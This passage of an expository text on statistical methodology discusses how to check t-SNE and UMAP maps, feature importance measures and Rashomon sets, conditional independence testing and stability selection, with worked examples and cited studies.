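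Another way to place a new point on a t-SNE map is to freeze the old points and move only the new one until the mismatch is as small as possible. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) use this method in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* to define a position for every possible input. It approximates rerunning t-SNE well only if adding one point hardly disturbs the rest. They tested this by deleting single points from four data sets. The layout changed by 4% to 7% of its overall size with 1,000 points, and by 3% to 4% with 5,000.

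Some points disturb the layout much more. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the data, the clusters disappeared. With so many dimensions, the original points are all about equally far from each other, and the average is about 30% closer to each of them than they are to one another. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took over much of their affinity. The researchers chose this point to disrupt the layout, so the result doesn't contradict the deletion test, but it shows that how well the approximation holds depends on which point is added.

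A mapping method also gives every new point a position, whether or not the point belongs on the map. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) used UMAP to place evenly scattered random points on a map of real cells, and the random points took on a structure like that of the cells. When Liu and colleagues mapped photographs of textures together with photographs of animals and vehicles, some textures ended up inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

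Placing a new point on the map still allows one held-out test. The analyst can find which old observations are closest to the new point in the original data, then check whether it lands near them on the map.

### Measures of map quality

Stress compares distances. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two observations in the data and dᵢⱼ the distance on the map, a common version is

stress = √[Σ(Dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / ΣDᵢⱼ²].

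A perfect map has a stress of 0. Non-metric stress, one of the measures collected in *DumbleDR* (2021), compares the ranking of the distances instead of their values.

Trustworthiness and continuity compare neighbours. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits both to Kaski and colleagues. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are points that are among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the data:

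T(k) = 1 − [2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ(rᵢⱼ − k).

Here n is the number of points, the sum covers every false neighbour j of every point i, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of j when the others are sorted by their distance from i in the data. A false neighbour that was really the 500th nearest therefore lowers the score far more than one that just missed the list of nearest neighbours. Continuity uses the same formula with the data and the map swapped, so it falls when the map separates true neighbours. Both measures equal 1 if the map preserves every neighbourhood. *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* (2026) uses both to score maps of radio signals after adding noise to protect users' locations.

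A paper ring illustrates the difference between continuity and trustworthiness. Cutting the ring and laying it out as a strip creates no false neighbours, but it separates the points on either side of the cut, which lowers continuity. Pressing the ring flat keeps neighbours together but brings points on the front and back into contact, which lowers trustworthiness.

Neighbour retention is the share of neighbours that survive:

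NR(k) = (1/nk) × Σᵢ (points among the k nearest to i both in the data and on the map).

It doesn't matter here whether a lost neighbour moved slightly or to the far side of the map.

These measures can conflict. Suppose four observations lie on a line at 0, 10, 21 and 31. Map A puts them at 0, 11, 21 and 32, and map B puts them at 0, 1, 30 and 31.

| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Stress (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.55 |
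| Trustworthiness, k = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Continuity, k = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Neighbour retention, k = 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Map A preserves every distance to within one unit, but it makes the two middle points each other's nearest neighbours, which they are not in the data. Map B preserves every nearest neighbour, but it shows two tight pairs with a wide gap between them. In the data, that gap is 11, only slightly more than the distance of 10 within each pair.

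Each measure therefore favours methods designed to preserve what it measures. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets, measuring how many of each point's 10 nearest neighbours stayed nearest on the map and how well distances on the map correlated with distances in the data. t-SNE, which is designed to preserve neighbours, kept the most neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to preserve distances, had the best correlations. *RNA velocity unraveled* notes that improving one measure of distortion often makes another worse, so adjusting a method's settings doesn't remove the conflict.

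A map can also score well on preserving neighbours yet lose the data's overall shape. *An evaluation framework for dimensionality reduction through sectional curvature* (2023) gives the example of a flat sheet that a map bends until it crosses itself, even though most points keep their neighbours. There is no agreed passing score either. De Bodt and colleagues write that the best achievable score for a given data set is usually unknown, so it often remains unclear whether a map is good enough.

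### The dispute over single-cell maps

These disagreements matter most in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells and nearly always publish a t-SNE or UMAP map. Chari and Pachter argue that these maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest on the map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells on the two lists combined. The average was consistently above 0.7. For a single cell, 0.7 means that about 14 of its 30 nearest neighbours in the data are also among its 30 nearest on the map.

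The map also preserved relations between cell types poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their distance from each other, the rankings on the map and in the data had a correlation of 0.4 at most. They also picked out small groups of cells in which every cell was equally far from the others within each group. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group were scattered in the same way on the map. Some distortion of these groups is unavoidable, because at most three points on a plane can all be equally far from each other, and the groups had up to eight cells.

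Distortions like these can lead to wrong practical conclusions. Chari and Pachter used two programs, each designed to mix cells from different datasets, to combine data from two sets of pancreas cells. In the full data, both programs had mixed the cells about equally well, but on the UMAP maps, one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed.

For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving distances as well as possible. They then scored the map on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, so they concluded that the shapes in ordinary maps are arbitrary.

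Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied only to this argument in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. The elephant did far worse than t-SNE and UMAP on other measures. More than 90% of a cell's neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were of its own type, compared with less than 62% on the elephant and on a two-dimensional PCA map. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also kept more than 15% of cells' 10 nearest neighbours in the original data, while the other two kept less than 5%.

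This is a convincing answer to the elephant example. It also confirms part of the original complaint, since every map in the comparison retained less than 40% of the neighbours. Both sides found that most of a cell's nearest neighbours on the map are not its nearest neighbours in the data. Lause and colleagues add that the replacements usually come from close by and are of the same type. The maps are therefore adequate for identifying a cell's type, but not for finding the cells that most resemble it.

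The cell types came from clustering the same data, so a map could score well by matching the results of the clustering algorithm. To address this, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. The simulation shows that these methods can find real groups, but not how often they display groups that don't exist.

Lause and colleagues calculated the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values when groups are better separated. It was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues think the original distances are misleading, because distances in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, which hides real groups. A critic could use the same result to argue that the maps exaggerate the separation.

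The two sides agree that the maps distort distances, that nobody should use map coordinates for further calculations, and that any insight needs checking in the full data. They disagree about whether a map is a good source of ideas to check. De Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders on this, but their review is not independent, since its authors include Leland McInnes, who introduced UMAP, and Kobak. The team reports that maps led them to clusters of retracted papers and to duplicated samples in their own work, which is good evidence that a map can be useful without being accurate.

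### False gaps and false clusters

More recent work explains how the false groups arise. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE gives the same maps if the same constant C is added to every squared distance in the data. The reason is visible in the formula for p(j|i). Each term in it becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) × exp(−C/2σᵢ²),

and the last factor is the same in the numerator and in every term of the sum below it, so it cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, so that points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. After adding 1,000, the distances are √1001 ≈ 31.6 and √1009 ≈ 31.8, which differ by 0.4%. The map still shows the same two groups.

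For any data set, however well clustered, there is an impostor data set with almost no separation between clusters that produces the same t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues built one for a data set of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the map of the real cells. UMAP doesn't have this property exactly, but its map of the impostor also looked much like its map of the real cells.

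Adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so every point in the impostor data set has the same neighbours as in the original. Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour retention are therefore the same for both data sets, and none of them can be used to detect that the map exaggerates the gaps.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge a defence of this behaviour. Random noise in thousands of measurements adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. If the constant came from such noise, ignoring it lets t-SNE recover groups that the noise had hidden. But the same map is misleading if the observations really are almost equally different from each other, and a reader can't tell from the map which case applies.

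Conversely, t-SNE can hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a finished t-SNE map of a large data set, no point can be separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the other points, however extreme it is in the data. In practice, they rarely saw a separation of more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

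Liu and colleagues traced two other faults to jumps in the placement of new points. They moved a new point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping groups. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. Intermediate observations therefore end up in one cluster or the other, and the map looks more certain than the data. The second fault appears when the perplexity is too low. The mismatch then has many small local minima where points get stuck, and the map breaks up into small, meaningless clusters.

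Two proposed scores, calculated for each point without labels, are meant to detect false gaps and false fragments in a map. The perturbation score is the distance a point moves on the map when the analyst changes its data moderately, and it is meant to find points near a false gap. The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to a tiny change in its data. Many high values scattered over the map are a sign of false fragments.

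In the experiment with texture photographs, the perturbation score ranked a randomly chosen texture above a randomly chosen ordinary image in the same cluster about 75% of the time. The figure was 70% for kernel PCA, an established method, and would be 50% for guessing. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one point. The exact version is also slow, taking 35 seconds per point on a laptop, though shortcuts reduced this to about half a second.

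Liu and colleagues used the singularity score to choose the perplexity. For 421 mouse stem cells they chose 25, whereas one of the two rules in a rival method, scDEED, gave 3. Neighbour preservation was 0.56 at a perplexity of 25 and 0.50 at 3. For a set of mouse brain cells they chose 95, and scDEED's other rule gave 145, which preserved neighbours slightly better (0.42 against 0.41).

Reliability scores can conflict as much as quality measures do. In one test, t-SNE wrongly tore the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, into two pieces. The perturbation score was high along the tear, but scDEED and another method, EMBEDR, which test whether a point's neighbourhood is preserved better than chance, marked most of the map as unreliable. Both results are reasonable, because a point can be far from any tear and still have the wrong neighbours.

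### Which readings can be checked

The easiest thing to check about a map is whether it preserves each point's neighbours. The analyst lists each point's nearest neighbours in the data, counts how many are still its neighbours on the map, and can colour each point by the result. The result depends on whether the map is compared with the original data or a reduced version. Biologists usually reduce gene expression data to about 50 principal components before drawing a map, and Chari and Pachter found that this step alone changed many of the neighbours.

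To check whether groups on a map are really separate, the analyst should go back to the original data and compare distances within the groups to distances between them. Comparing the map with one made from artificial data without groups is as useful here as it is for clusterings. If intermediate points have high perturbation scores, the gap between groups may be false. Agreement between the map and a clustering of the full data is weaker evidence, because popular programs such as Scanpy and Seurat use the same network of nearest neighbours for both. Labels that come from outside the mapped data are better evidence, such as the barcode in one of Chari and Pachter's data sets that recorded which of 96 drug combinations each cell had received.

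Nobody should read distances between groups off a t-SNE or UMAP map, and *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* gives the same warning. The average distance between two groups is easy to calculate from the data, so the map isn't needed for this. De Bodt and colleagues note that on the genotype maps, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two clusters, which could mislead readers about how separate human populations are.

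Continuous paths are the hardest patterns to confirm. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists trajectories that don't exist in the data among the known artefacts of these methods, and t-SNE can also break up a real path. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from brain tissue grown in the laboratory for up to 120 days. PHATE, a method designed to show gradual change, showed a continuous path from young to old, while UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters.

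In this case the researchers knew the age of each sample, so they could test the order of the cells along the path like any other prediction. Without such dates, biologists often infer the direction of development from gene activity and draw it as arrows on the map. Chari and Pachter redrew one such map with 50 neighbours per cell instead of 17, and some arrows changed direction. Even correct dates confirm only the order of the samples, because sequencing destroys the cell and nobody has watched one of these cells move along the path.

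## What a feature importance ranking is a claim about

Feature importance is easier to validate than clustering or mapping because the data include an outcome. But accurate predictions for held-out communities in the crime data don't establish whether housing density should rank first, partly because readers disagree about what ranking first means.

### Three target quantities

A programmer may want to know how much this model's predictions depend on housing density. A statistician may ask how much housing density helps to predict crime in the population, regardless of the model used. A city planner is more likely to care how much crime would change if the city built more densely. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call these algorithmic, population and causal importance. They quote Hama, Mase and Owen, who wrote that "there is no ground truth for variable importance",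 only several definitions with different drawbacks.

A ranking can be right about one of these quantities and wrong about another. Suppose a substance in the blood causes a disease, and a hospital stores each patient's reading in two databases. The lasso may happen to select only the column from the second database. A ranking that puts this column first is correct about the model but misleading about the population, because the other column would predict the disease equally well. Importance for prediction can also mislead about causes. For example, a barometer's reading helps predict storms, but changing the reading would not prevent them.

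In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion recommend choosing the target quantity first, then a way to estimate it, and finally a guarantee about the errors. They complain that in much of the literature, researchers start with some operation on a fitted model and ask later what the resulting number means. Permutation importance dates from 2001, and by their account nobody formally studied what it estimates until 2022.

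### Three measures and a duplicated column

Let μ(X) be the best possible prediction of the outcome Y from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ(X) the best possible prediction without feature j. Drop-one importance, which statisticians call LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), is the increase in squared error when feature j is missing:

drop-one(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²].

Dividing by the variance of Y turns this into a loss of explained variance.

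Permutation importance keeps a single model f and shuffles the column for feature j:

permutation(j) = E[(Y − f(X with feature j shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²].

Shapley importance comes from a method in game theory for dividing a payout among players. Features enter the model one at a time, and each gets credit for the explained variance it adds. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of entry. The values add up to the explained variance of the full model.

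An example with a duplicated column shows how far these measures can diverge. Let

Y = X₁ + 0.6X₃ + noise,

where X₁ and X₃ are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.64. X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. The variance of Y is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2, so X₁ explains 1/2 = 0.50 of it and X₃ explains 0.36/2 = 0.18.

Dropping either X₁ or X₂ alone does not reduce performance because the other is still available. X₁ adds 0.50 in the half of the orders where it enters before X₂ and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.25. X₃ adds 0.18 in every order.

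Permutation importance depends on the model, so it can differ between two models that make the same predictions. Model A is X₁ + 0.6X₃, and model B is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.6X₃. Their predictions match in every case because X₁ and X₂ are always equal. Shuffling a feature inserts a wrong value as well as removing the right one, which doubles the increase in error, so the table shows half the increase to keep all the rows on one scale.

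| Share of the variance of Y | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Drop-one | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Permutation, model A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Permutation, model B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.18 |

X₃ comes first in two of the five rows. If another copy of X₁ is added to the data, the three copies share the 0.50, so each one's Shapley value falls to 0.17 and X₃ moves into first place. The best achievable test error is 0.64 with or without the extra copy, so no test of the predictions could reveal the change in ranking.

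Features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often overlap. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that was a multiple of the first. The Shapley method still gave the second feature a share of the importance. In theory that share is 18% of the variance, the average of the 0.6² = 36% that the second feature explains when it enters first and the 0% it explains when it enters second. In another simulation, *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) computed a standard random forest importance score from the splits in the trees. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, pure noise features received the highest average scores over 1,000 runs.

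### Whether shared information should count

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Drop-one importance meets this requirement, but Shapley importance does not. Their framework assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out duplicates first or keeping one representative of each group.

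They accept that the right treatment of overlap depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house overlaps heavily with its floor area. Measuring only what each contributes uniquely would lower the importance of both, which may not suit someone who only wants useful predictors. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) make a similar distinction in *Disentangled Feature Importance* between selecting features and attributing a signal to them. A laboratory deciding which tests to stop buying needs drop-one importance. A biologist studying a group of genes that rise and fall together may want to know that all of them carry the signal.

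For attribution, Du and colleagues transform the features into independent ones, measure the importance of those, and map the results back to the original features. In a linear model with normally distributed features, their method reproduces an older formula for dividing up explained variance. Applied to the duplicated column, that formula gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.18, the same values as Shapley, and adding another copy dilutes the shares in the same way. These shares are reasonable if the question is how much of the signal each column carries, but they are a poor guide to which measurement matters most.

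Verdinelli and Wasserman tried to remove the effect of correlation by asking what the drop-one importance would be if the feature were independent of the others. Estimating this requires predictions for combinations that hardly occur, such as a house with ten rooms and a floor area of 30 square metres. A random forest has to extrapolate there and can be badly wrong. Ordinary shuffling also creates such combinations. Conditional permutation avoids them by drawing the replacement value from cases whose other features match, but Du and colleagues prove that, for squared error, this method estimates the same quantity as drop-one importance. In the example where X₂ determines X₁, the replacement for X₁ would always equal the original value.

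When two columns are identical, the data can't determine how much of the effect belongs to each. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls this "an impossible inferential task" and argues that an infinitely wide confidence interval is the appropriate result. That seems less misleading than giving each column a small importance score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that neither matters.

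A practical alternative is to measure the importance of groups of features. Dropping X₁ and X₂ together gives an importance of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for X₃. Adding more copies of X₁ doesn't change these values as long as the analyst puts the copies in the same group. Allen's lecture slides, *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), include a score that can help find such groups. The score is the sum of two features' drop-one importances minus the importance of the pair. For X₁ and X₂ this gives 0 + 0 − 0.50 = −0.50. Allen interprets a negative score as a sign that two features are important and correlated but don't interact.

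### What held-out data can test

Allen and colleagues suggest validating a selection of features by fitting a model that uses only those features and measuring its error on held-out data. In the example, the lowest possible errors are:

| Features in the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.64 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.64 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.00 |
| X₁ | 1.00 |
| X₃ | 1.64 |

This test can show that a selection is bad. The two features with the highest Shapley values are X₁ and X₂, but that pair is no better than X₁ alone and clearly worse than X₁ with X₃. Keeping only the feature with the highest drop-one importance would leave X₃, which is the worst of the three on its own.

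It is harder to say when a selection has passed. Allen and colleagues point out that a small model's error is often not comparable to that of a model with all the features, so it is unclear what counts as good enough. A clinic that pays for every measurement might accept an error of 1.00 from X₁ alone, while a biologist looking for everything that affects Y would not. Requiring no increase in error doesn't help much. In a small test set, chance variation can hide the increase from leaving out a useful feature, and in a very large one, a selection would fail for leaving out a feature that improves predictions by a trivial amount.

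Even a perfect score isn't enough to identify a single correct selection of features, because selecting X₁ with X₃ scores the same on every possible test set as selecting X₂ with X₃. The same is true of the rules for the two genes that rise and fall together.

### The multiplicity of good models

Ties of this kind don't require duplicates. Breiman (2001) named the multiplicity of good models after *Rashomon*, the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. His example was a regression that selects five of 30 variables, which can be done in 142,506 ways. He presented three equations that used different variables and had errors within 1% of one another. Each equation suggests a different account of what drives the outcome. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that analysts would be unable to tell which model generated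 the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, respond by studying all the good models. They define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is within ε of a reference model's. They calculate each model's reliance on a feature by dividing its error after the feature is shuffled by its error before, so 1 means no reliance. They report the lowest and highest reliance in the set.

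In the duplicated-column example, every model aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂ + 0.6X₃ with a between 0 and 1 has the lowest possible error. Reliance on X₁ is (0.64 + 2a²)/0.64, which runs from 1 to about 4.1, and the range for X₂ is the same. Reliance on X₃ is about 2.1 in every model. The ranges show that a good model must use X₃ but can omit either X₁ or X₂ individually. They don't show that it must use at least one of the two, because that requires measuring reliance on the pair as a group.

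Fisher and colleagues used this method on COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the program, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its published scores and calculated how much any accurate model could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes, as they state, that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

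More recent work has made it practical to list thousands of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one called anneal and −0.22 on one called bank. When the best 100 trees were used instead of one, τ rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. So on some data sets, the best tree's ranking is almost useless as a summary of what good trees have in common.

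*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saved the 1,000 best sparse models for a simulated problem with 1,000 features and counted how often each feature appeared. Such counts can mislead when features overlap. In the duplicated-column example, both of the best two pairs contain X₃ but only one contains X₁, so X₃ would again rank higher. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures are unstable even when computed over a whole Rashomon set, so considering many models doesn't remove the dependence on the sample.

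### Confidence intervals for drop-one importance

Drop-one importance is a difference between two prediction errors, so held-out data can provide an interval for it. The analyst splits the data and trains two models on the first part, one with feature j and one without. For each case in the second part, the analyst subtracts the full model's error from the smaller model's. The average of these n differences estimates the importance, and the 95% interval is

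average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)/√n.

If both models are the best possible and the variables are normally distributed, the typical interval for X₃ with 1,000 held-out cases would be 0.36 ± 0.07 in squared error, or 0.18 ± 0.03 as a share of the variance. Such an interval requires few assumptions, for much the same reason that a test error does. However, it measures only how useful feature j is to these two trained models. In her slides, Allen lists further drawbacks: splitting the data reduces statistical power, the result depends on the random split, and refitting a model for every feature is slow.

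Allen's group avoids the split by training thousands of models on tiny random subsets of both cases and features, called minipatches. To predict case i without feature j, they average the predictions of the models that used neither. The theory behind the intervals requires bounded predictions, small enough minipatches and a large number of them. In the slides, the group applies the method to 507 people in a study of ageing, using the activity of 86 genes in the brain after death as features to predict a measure of cognition shortly before death. Other researchers had already linked one of the selected genes, ZFP36, to Alzheimer's disease. Another, RNU1-9, had no known link, and Allen describes it as a new target to study.

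An interval for the population quantity requires more assumptions. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines importance as a property of the process that generates the data, independent of any particular model. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same framework, measuring how much predictive power the best possible predictor loses without a group of features. Nobody has the best possible predictor, so a valid interval requires the fitted models to approach it quickly enough as the data grow. For the standard interval, Verdinelli and Wasserman require the true relationship to have smoothness greater than half the number of features. With 20 features, the relationship must have roughly more than ten derivatives, which nobody can verify from data.

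The fitted models can also be biased. In a simulation with one feature of interest and 20 others, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated the feature's importance, and did so more as the correlation between features increased. They largely corrected this by fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals. This correction suits relationships that are close to linear, as the one in their simulation was.

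Confidence intervals for a feature's importance are least reliable near zero, where an analyst most needs them to decide whether the feature matters. With the best possible models, dropping X₁ in the example changes no prediction, so every difference is 0 and the interval has no width. The usual normal approximation also fails close to zero. In 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman knew of three remedies, all of which widen the interval, and they called them all ad hoc.

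### Knockoffs

Many analysts keep the top ten or twenty features of a ranking, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that this does not control how many of them are false discoveries. Knockoffs are designed to provide that control. For each feature, the analyst generates an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome beyond what the real features supply. The analyst then fits a model to both sets and keeps the features whose importance exceeds that of their counterparts by a large enough margin. The margin limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that add no information about the outcome given the rest.

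The method works with any model, but the analyst has to know the joint distribution of the features or approximate it closely. Allen and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation in many fields. Knowing the distribution this well is more plausible when the analyst has many unlabelled cases from which to learn how the features vary together.

Knockoffs don't resolve the problem of duplicates. The knockoff of X₁ must have a correlation of 1 with X₂, which makes it another exact copy, so X₁ can never score higher than it does. The procedure will therefore select neither X₁ nor X₂. This is correct by the procedure's definition, since neither adds anything given the other, but a biologist who read the output as a list of causes would miss the most important one.

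### Shah and Peters's impossibility result

Knockoffs and drop-one importance address the same null hypothesis, that a feature X and the outcome Y are independent given the other features Z, or p(x, y | z) = p(x | z)p(y | z). If an analyst could test this without assumptions, a claim that a feature matters in the population would have a guarantee comparable to the one for test error.

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this kind exists when Z is continuous. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution the data come from, then it will also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence and the sample size. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

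*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Z is a random number, and X and Y are each the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate noise. Once Z is known exactly, X adds no information about Y. But an analyst who doesn't think to look at the thirtieth digit will see a strong relation between X and Y that Z seems unable to explain.

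Shah and Peters show that every real dependence has counterfeits of this kind. They encode a rounded version of X in the low-order digits of Z, which changes the data too little for the test to detect. X and Y are then independent given Z, so a test that often detects the real dependence must also often report a false one in the altered distribution.

Testing can still work despite the theorem, because information about genes is unlikely to be hidden in the thirtieth decimal place. But the analyst has to use knowledge from outside the data to rule out some distributions in advance. Hoeffding's inequality requires no such knowledge about how the features relate to the outcome. This is one of the clearest theoretical differences between validating a prediction and validating an interpretation.

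Useful tests remain possible in several situations. If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can test for independence separately within each. If the distribution of X given Z is known, as knockoffs assume, valid tests with real power exist. Otherwise the analyst can restrict the null hypothesis to relationships that a regression can learn. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, takes this last approach:

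1. Predict X from Z, and Y from Z.
2. For each case, multiply the two prediction errors to get Rᵢ.
3. Compute T = √n × (average of Rᵢ)/(standard deviation of Rᵢ).

If X and Y are independent given Z and the regressions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are evidence that X matters. The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared distances from the true conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 cases, both distances should be well below 0.01. This condition is fairly mild, but held-out data can't fully confirm it, because a regression's test error includes unpredictable noise. In the thirtieth-digit example, the digit would look like noise. The test also misses any dependence that leaves the average product of the errors at zero, as can happen when Y depends only on the square of X.

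He and colleagues studied a more flexible relative of this test that can detect such patterns. They traced its frequent false alarms to errors in estimating how X and Y depend on Z, and proved that the problem disappears when both relationships are known perfectly. Tuning the test to detect more real dependence also tended to produce more false alarms. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) limits false alarms over a finite period of data collection, provided the estimates are accurate enough. Its method produced substantially fewer false alarms than earlier methods on several difficult benchmarks and remained competitive at detecting real dependence.

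### Variables missing from the data

All these methods measure a feature's importance relative to the set of recorded features. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, illustrate this with credit data from FICO. When the share of a borrower's accounts with a balance was the only feature, it appeared significant for predicting default. As they added other features, the interval for its importance came to include zero. An external estimate of the borrower's risk remained significant throughout. Both analyses of the account balances were correct, because they measured importance relative to different sets of features.

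Donnelly and colleagues try to bound the importance a feature would have if the missing variables were available. Their method collects every model whose error on the recorded features is below a limit, then reports the range of the feature's importance across those models, with an allowance for sampling error. The limit must be loose enough to include the true relationship at every value of the missing variables. The analyst has to choose it by judgement, because the data contain no information about those variables. Choosing a looser limit to be safe widens the range, perhaps until it includes zero.

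The same difficulty applies to causal claims. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula connecting reliance on a yes-or-no feature to that feature's causal effects, but learning about causes from it requires data on whatever influences both the feature and the outcome. An experiment can avoid this requirement. In the hospital with two databases, doctors could lower the level of the substance in randomly chosen patients and see whether fewer of them became ill. Editing the second database would not affect anyone's health, even if its column ranked highly.

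## What agreement across repeated samples shows

Such an experiment is often impossible, and many analysts have only the data in which they made the discovery. They then usually measure stability instead of accuracy. They change the data slightly, repeat the analysis many times and count what recurs. If a cluster of tumours disappears whenever they leave out a random third of the patients, it was probably an accident of who was in the sample. A cluster that keeps recurring is harder to interpret, because things other than real structure can also make a result recur.

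*Clustering stability*, von Luxburg's (2010) review of the theory, lists several ways to change the data: drawing random subsamples, adding noise, projecting the data at random onto fewer dimensions, and simulating new data from a fitted model. The change must be small enough to preserve the structure the analyst is looking for, but large enough that the result can vary. She notes that this trade-off is hard to quantify.

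Averages give a rough guide to how much results vary between subsamples. The averages of two random 50% subsamples differ about as much as those of two new samples the size of the full data set. Two random 70% subsamples share most of their members, so their averages differ only about two-thirds as much. Agreement between 70% subsamples therefore tends to overstate how well a result would hold in new data.

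### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a method for choosing features. With the lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the cases.
2. Run the lasso on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep each feature that the lasso selected in at least a share π of the halves, such as 90%.

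The full version also varies the strength of the lasso's penalty and uses each feature's highest share. Its main attraction is a limit on the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q²/((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of features and q is the average number selected from each half. With 1,000 features and π = 0.9, an analyst who stops the lasso after 28 features should expect at most one false selection.

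The limit comes from pairing each half with the cases left out of it. A feature selected in 90% of the halves must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. The two halves of a pair have no cases in common, so a feature with a q/p chance of selection in one half has a (q/p)² chance of selection in both. The share of pairs in which both halves select it therefore averages (q/p)², and by Markov's inequality that share reaches 0.8 with probability at most (q/p)²/0.8. Adding up this bound over p features gives the formula.

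Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces riboflavin, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to riboflavin production. When they set the penalty by cross-validation, the usual choice for prediction, the lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by how often the lasso selected them, the top four were all unshuffled.

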